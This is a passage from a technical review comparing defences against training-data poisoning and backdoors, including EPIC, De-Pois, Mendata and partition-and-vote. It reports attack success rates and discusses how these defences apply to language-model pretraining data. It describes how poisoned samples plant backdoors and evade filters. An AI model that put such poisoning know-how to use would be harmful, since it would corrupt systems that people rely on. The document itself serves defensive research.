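When the defender knew the true class centres, the upper bound on test error with 30% poison was 7% for handwritten ones and sevens and 10% for images of dogs and fish. On IMDB film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the defender again knew the true centres. When the defender had to estimate the centres from the contaminated data, 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poison shifted a class centre, which changed the direction along which the filter measured distance. The filter still protected the digits against up to 5% poison.

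The same calculation could cover ROBOT if the user runs it separately on each class with a clean trusted set. ROBOT flags every sample that lies farther than its cap r from all the trusted samples, so whatever it keeps lies in a ball of radius r around one of them. For a linear classifier with the hinge loss, which these experiments used, the largest loss in the ball around a trusted sample x<sub>v</sub> with label y is

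$$\max\big(0,\ 1-y\langle\theta,x_v\rangle+r\lVert\theta\rVert\big).$$

The filter's slack therefore adds at most εr‖θ‖ to the limit, and this term is again mass times distance. With ε = 3%, r = 4 and ‖θ‖ = 1, it adds at most 0.12. SinkWF and SlicedWF don't allow such a simple calculation, because the poison affects which points they keep.

### Features of a trained model

Three older filters train a model on the suspect data and use its features to look for images that don't fit their class:

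- Spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry introduced in 2018, find the direction in which a class's features vary most and remove the images farthest along it.
- Activation clustering splits the features of each class into groups and treats an unusually small group as suspicious.
- Deep nearest neighbours, or deep k-NN, removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its k nearest neighbours.

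Spectral signatures, activation clustering and deep k-NN each resemble a kind of transport filter. Spectral signatures use a single slice in a chosen direction, activation clustering looks for a separate group, as SinkWF does, and deep k-NN checks features against labels, as LAVA does.

Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022), in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, tested all three against gradient matching. This attack slightly alters some training images, but not their labels, to make the model misclassify one chosen target image. The attacker altered 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The last row shows Yang and colleagues' own method, EPIC, at its mildest setting.

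| Defence | Attack success, 40 epochs | Accuracy, 40 epochs | Minutes, 40 epochs | Attack success, 200 epochs | Accuracy, 200 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 92.5% | 15 | 45% | 95.0% |
| Deep k-NN | 21% | 91.9% | 145 | – | – |
| Spectral signatures | 17% | 90.1% | 40 | 10% | 93.0% |
| Activation clustering | 9% | 84.2% | 31 | 11% | 90.9% |
| EPIC | 2.7% | 90.9% | 22 | 2.3% | 92.5% |

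Deep k-NN took almost ten times as long as ordinary training and stopped very few attacks. Activation clustering stopped more, but accuracy fell by eight percentage points in the shorter runs.

The older filters also do badly when there is a lot of poison. In *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024) tested them in transfer learning, where a user trains a small classifier on the features of an existing network. They set the poison at 14% and counted only attacks that succeeded without a defence. Against gradient matching, 48% of attacks still succeeded with deep k-NN and 66% with spectral signatures. Against Bullseye Polytope, which surrounds the target with poisoned images in feature space, the rates were 66% and 55%.

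De Gaspari and colleagues' own filter brought both rates down to about 4%, with almost no loss of accuracy. For each image, it records the mean and variance of every channel at the network's batch normalization layers, which rescale the signals at several depths. It then compares this "characteristic vector" with the average for each class and removes the image if the closest class isn't the one on its label. The method works because a successful poisoned image has to move towards the target's class, even though its label stays the same.

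The experiment used 50 clean images per class, or 500 in total. If the 14% refers to those 500 images, there were about 70 poisoned images, all labelled "ship", and at most 50 clean ships. A joint transport search within that class would remove the clean images, because they are the smaller group. Poisoned images would also dominate the average for ships, which makes the success of the characteristic vectors harder to explain. The filter needs a pretrained network, and De Gaspari and colleagues didn't test it against an attacker who tries to evade it.

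### Isolated gradients

EPIC looks at how each image would change the model during training. Yang and colleagues found that only about 8% of the 500 poisoned images, or 40, were responsible for a successful attack when they trained a model from scratch. These images start from different originals and move towards the target along different paths, so their gradients resemble neither each other's nor those of their class. The procedure is:

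1. Train normally for at least ten epochs.
2. For each image, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input of the network's last layer.
3. In each class, choose a set of representative images, called medoids, so that the total distance from every image to its nearest medoid is as small as possible.
4. Assign each image to its nearest medoid, and drop every medoid that has no other image assigned to it.
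5. Train for a few more epochs and repeat steps 2 to 4.

Step 3 is a transport problem. It moves all the gradients in a class onto a few of them, called medoids, with the smallest total distance. Each medoid can receive any amount of mass. In practice, a greedy algorithm finds an approximate solution. For the values 0, 1, 2, 3 and 10 with two medoids, one optimal choice is 2 and 10, with a total distance of 4. The 10 receives only its own mass, so EPIC drops it. If there are three 10s, they share a medoid and EPIC keeps all of them.

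EPIC therefore misses tight clusters, which SinkWF finds best. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could try to cluster the poisoned gradients, but they argue that this would make the attack much harder. They didn't test such an attack. Their theorem limits how much dropping samples can change the training loss, but not the attack's success.

Later tests of EPIC were less favourable. In De Gaspari and colleagues' test, it stopped every attack but reduced accuracy from 89% to at most 74%. They attribute the difference from Yang and colleagues' results to the much smaller fine-tuning set. When Huang, Gong and Reiter (2023) allowed pixel changes of up to 16 levels in *Mendata*, 5 of 20 targeted attacks succeeded against EPIC, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported no successes in 20 attempts in a similar setting.

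### A critic trained on clean data

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *De-Pois*, use a trusted set to train a detector. De-Pois relies on generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces artificial samples and another network learns to tell them from real ones. It has three steps:

1. Train a generator on the trusted samples and their labels, and use it to enlarge the trusted set to the size of the training set.
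2. Train a second generator together with a critic, a network that approximates the function ψ in the dual form of W1, and keep the critic.
3. Flag a training sample if the critic's output is more than 1.96 standard deviations below its mean on the enlarged trusted set.

Transport has an indirect role in De-Pois. The W1 distance is a difference between two averages of the critic's outputs, so a single output is closer to a dual potential, although Chen and colleagues write that it represents the Wasserstein distance between a generated sample and a real one. LAVA's potentials come from comparing the training data with the trusted set, so poison affects them directly. De-Pois instead compares clean data with imitations of clean data, which doesn't require the critic to give poisoned samples low values.

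Chen and colleagues report average accuracy and F1 scores above 0.9, where F1 combines precision and recall. Their figures for clean-label attacks on CIFAR-10 are consistent with a test set that has about five clean images for each poisoned one and counts clean images as the positive class. On such a test set, a filter that flags nothing would have an accuracy of 0.83 and an F1 of 0.91, so the reported scores are less impressive than they look.

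With a trusted set equal to 20% of the data, De-Pois had an accuracy of 0.87 and an F1 of 0.92. The published scores imply that it kept 94% of the clean images but caught only about half of the poisoned ones. Deep k-NN kept 93% and caught about 83%. When the trusted set was only 5% of the data, De-Pois's accuracy fell to 0.76, lower than if it had flagged nothing. It did much better against flipped labels in a small dataset with two features. With the 20% trusted set, its accuracy there was 0.93, compared with 0.84 for the best alternative.

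Training is also slow. Chen and colleagues report 654 seconds of critic training for every 500 CIFAR-10 images on an older graphics card. If the time grows in proportion to the number of images, 50,000 would take about 18 hours, not counting the time to generate artificial images.

### Repairing images with a transport distance

Mendata, the method of Huang and colleagues, changes suspicious images instead of removing them. It starts with a reference set that is mostly clean and treats the remaining training images as untrusted:

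1. Compute the features of all images with a pretrained network.
2. Train a small critic network to approximate W1 between the features of the untrusted images and those of the reference set.
3. Take the untrusted images with the highest critic values, 5% of them for CIFAR-10, and adjust their pixels to lower those values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for up to 30 rounds, then double the changes and train the model on the repaired images together with the reference set.

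Mendata relies mainly on transport. Its critic's value for an image approximates the image's dual potential, the quantity LAVA uses to rank samples. Mendata uses this value both to choose images and to decide how to change them. The written objective also penalises large changes, but Huang and colleagues set this penalty to zero in their experiments and limited the changes by stopping early.

In a test of Mendata on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, a backdoor attack succeeded 89% of the time without a defence. With a perfectly clean reference set of 4,950 images, Mendata reduced this to 2.8% and kept accuracy at 91.3%. Random noise reduced it only to 36%, and Friendly Noise, which makes the largest changes that leave a model's predictions nearly the same, only to 37%. This is good evidence that the direction of the changes matters. Running the same procedure with another distance would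 show whether that direction has to come from transport.

Mendata depends heavily on its reference set. When 0.9% of a larger reference set was poisoned, barely less than the 1% in the full data, the backdoor's success rate rose to 32%. Under the same conditions, 7 of 20 targeted attacks succeeded, compared with 4 for random noise. Huang and colleagues also tested an attacker who limits pixel changes to 4 levels instead of 16 to stay closer to the clean distribution. This made Mendata slightly less effective, but it also weakened the attack. An attacker who optimised the poison against the critic would be a harder test.

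### Voting between separate models

Partition-and-vote training is designed to tolerate some poisoned samples in the training data. Levine and Feizi's deep partition aggregation (2021) divides the data into separate parts, trains one model on each and makes each prediction by a vote among the models. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part independently of the other samples, so one added sample can affect only one model.

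This gives an exact guarantee. Suppose 40 of 51 models vote "cat" and 11 vote "dog". Each poisoned sample can change at most one vote, so 14 of them can at most narrow the count to 26 to 25. The prediction is therefore safe against any 14 added samples, whatever they look like and however much the attacker knows, but a fifteenth could change it.

Splitting the training data between models leaves each one with very little. A prediction is guaranteed against 500 added images, as many as the attackers altered in the CIFAR-10 tests, only if the winning label leads by more than 1,000 votes. That takes at least 1,001 models, even if they all agree, so each model gets at most about 50 of the 50,000 images. Huang and colleagues note that such defences tolerate only a tiny fraction of poison and often reduce accuracy.

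A transport filter can break this guarantee if the user runs it on the whole dataset before splitting it into parts. One poisoned sample can change the transport plan and so change which clean samples the filter removes from many parts. Filtering each part separately avoids this, as does comparing each sample only with a fixed trusted set.

### Training on practice attacks

Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)*, defend a model by attacking it throughout training. In every batch, they choose some images as targets and alter others to make the model misclassify those targets. They then train on the whole batch with the correct labels, so the model learns to classify the targets correctly despite the poison. Each practice attack takes five optimisation steps instead of the usual 250, because the defender can attack the current model directly, while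 a real attacker has to prepare the poison on a substitute model.

Yang and colleagues tested this defence in the same 40-epoch test as the older filters. Its middle setting reduced the success rate of gradient matching from 25% to 1% and kept accuracy at 90.7%, but training took 122 minutes instead of 15. When they doubled the permitted pixel changes, the attack succeeded 10% of the time with that setting and 90% of the time without a defence.

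Geiping and colleagues report that the method also withstands attacks designed to defeat it, but the defender has to choose in advance how large a change to prepare for. A transport filter could complement it, since the filter detects large changes more easily than small ones. Using the filter to remove samples far outside the chosen limit would be sensible, but nobody appears to have tested this combination.

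### Defences for language-model data

Most of these methods don't carry over directly to language-model pretraining. Spectral signatures, activation clustering, deep k-NN and EPIC all work within or between labelled classes, and most pretraining text has no class labels. EPIC also drops a sample only after training has used it several times, whereas pretraining often uses a document only once.

The vote's guarantee would hold for text, but it would require many models, each trained on much less data. Blocking the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments would take at least 501 models. Splitting the study's largest training set equally among them would give each about 520 million tokens, compared with 12 billion for the study's smallest model.

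The weak signal from so few poisoned documents is a bigger problem for a sliced filter than computing time. The lowest rate of planted poison in any filter test described here is LAVA's 0.1%, about 600 times the share in Souly and colleagues' largest training set. Sorting 155 million documents along 1,000 directions takes about 4 trillion comparisons, which is much less computation than training the model.

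Fine-tuning data is easier to filter because the sets are smaller and usually pair each prompt with a desired response, which can serve as a kind of label. In the 2025 tests, LAVA performed about as well as KAIROS on the one fine-tuning attack but did worse on poisoned news texts.

Some newer filters, such as TraceGuard (2026), combine several features instead of using a single score. A transport score could be one of these features, but an attacker could still plant more documents in response.

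### The defences side by side

The table compares what each defence requires and how thoroughly researchers have tested it. Compute figures relative to ordinary training come from Yang and colleagues' 40-epoch runs. Poison rates are the lowest among the results described here, and "none known" means no published test by an informed attacker was found.

| Defence | Requirements | Cost | Lowest poison rate | Guarantee | Test by an informed attacker |
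|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from class centres | Labels | Very low | 3% | Approximate limit on average loss | Yes, often evaded |
| Spectral signatures | Labels, trained model | 2.7 times training | 1% | None | Yes, evaded |
| Activation clustering | Labels, trained model | 2.1 times training | 1% | None | Yes, evaded |
| Deep k-NN | Labels, trained model | 9.7 times training | 1% | None | None known |
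| Characteristic vectors | Labels, pretrained network | One pass through the network | 14% | None | None known |
| EPIC | Labels, model in training | 1.1 to 1.5 times training | 1% | Limit on change in training loss | Discussed but not run |
| De-Pois | Labels, trusted set | Two generative networks | 5% | None | None known |
| Mendata | Mostly clean reference set, pretrained network | Up to 30 rounds of critic training | 1% | None | Only with smaller pixel changes |
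| Partition and vote | Labels | One model per part | Not applicable | Exact, for each prediction | Covered by the guarantee |
| Practice attacks | Labels, limit on pixel changes | 8 times training | 1% | None | Yes, reported to hold |
| SWAD and FEAD | Distance and vote thresholds | High for SWAD, low for FEAD | No poison tested | None | None known |
| SinkWF and SlicedWF | Contamination rate | Hundreds of transport calculations | 5%, planted clusters | Limit on W1 for the exact filter | None known |
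| LAVA | Labels, trusted set, feature network | One large transport calculation | 0.1% | Limit on loss under assumptions | None known |

### Where transport adds something

SWAD, FEAD and Wasserstein Filtering are the only methods in the table that need no labels, no model and no trusted set, so they can run before any model exists and on data without classes, such as the hourly electricity readings from Montréal. In these settings they are most useful for gross errors, and Wasserstein Filtering also suits tight clusters that make up several percent of the data. A user with labels and a trained model can do better against subtle poison with the other defences.

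The clearest test of transport combined with another defence is in *Mendata*. Huang and colleagues used deep k-NN to choose the 3,000 most trustworthy images in each CIFAR-10 class, then repaired the other 20,000 images instead of discarding them:

| Treatment of the other images | Backdoor success | Accuracy | Targeted attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 4.3% | 84.2% | 1 of 20 |
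| Add random noise | 30.6% | 89.1% | 0 of 20 |
| Add Friendly Noise | 38.3% | 89.1% | 0 of 20 |
| Repair them with Mendata | 5.0% | 89.6% | 0 of 20 |

In the backdoor tests, Mendata was almost as safe as discarding the images and recovered about five percentage points of accuracy. Against targeted attacks, transport did no better than random noise.
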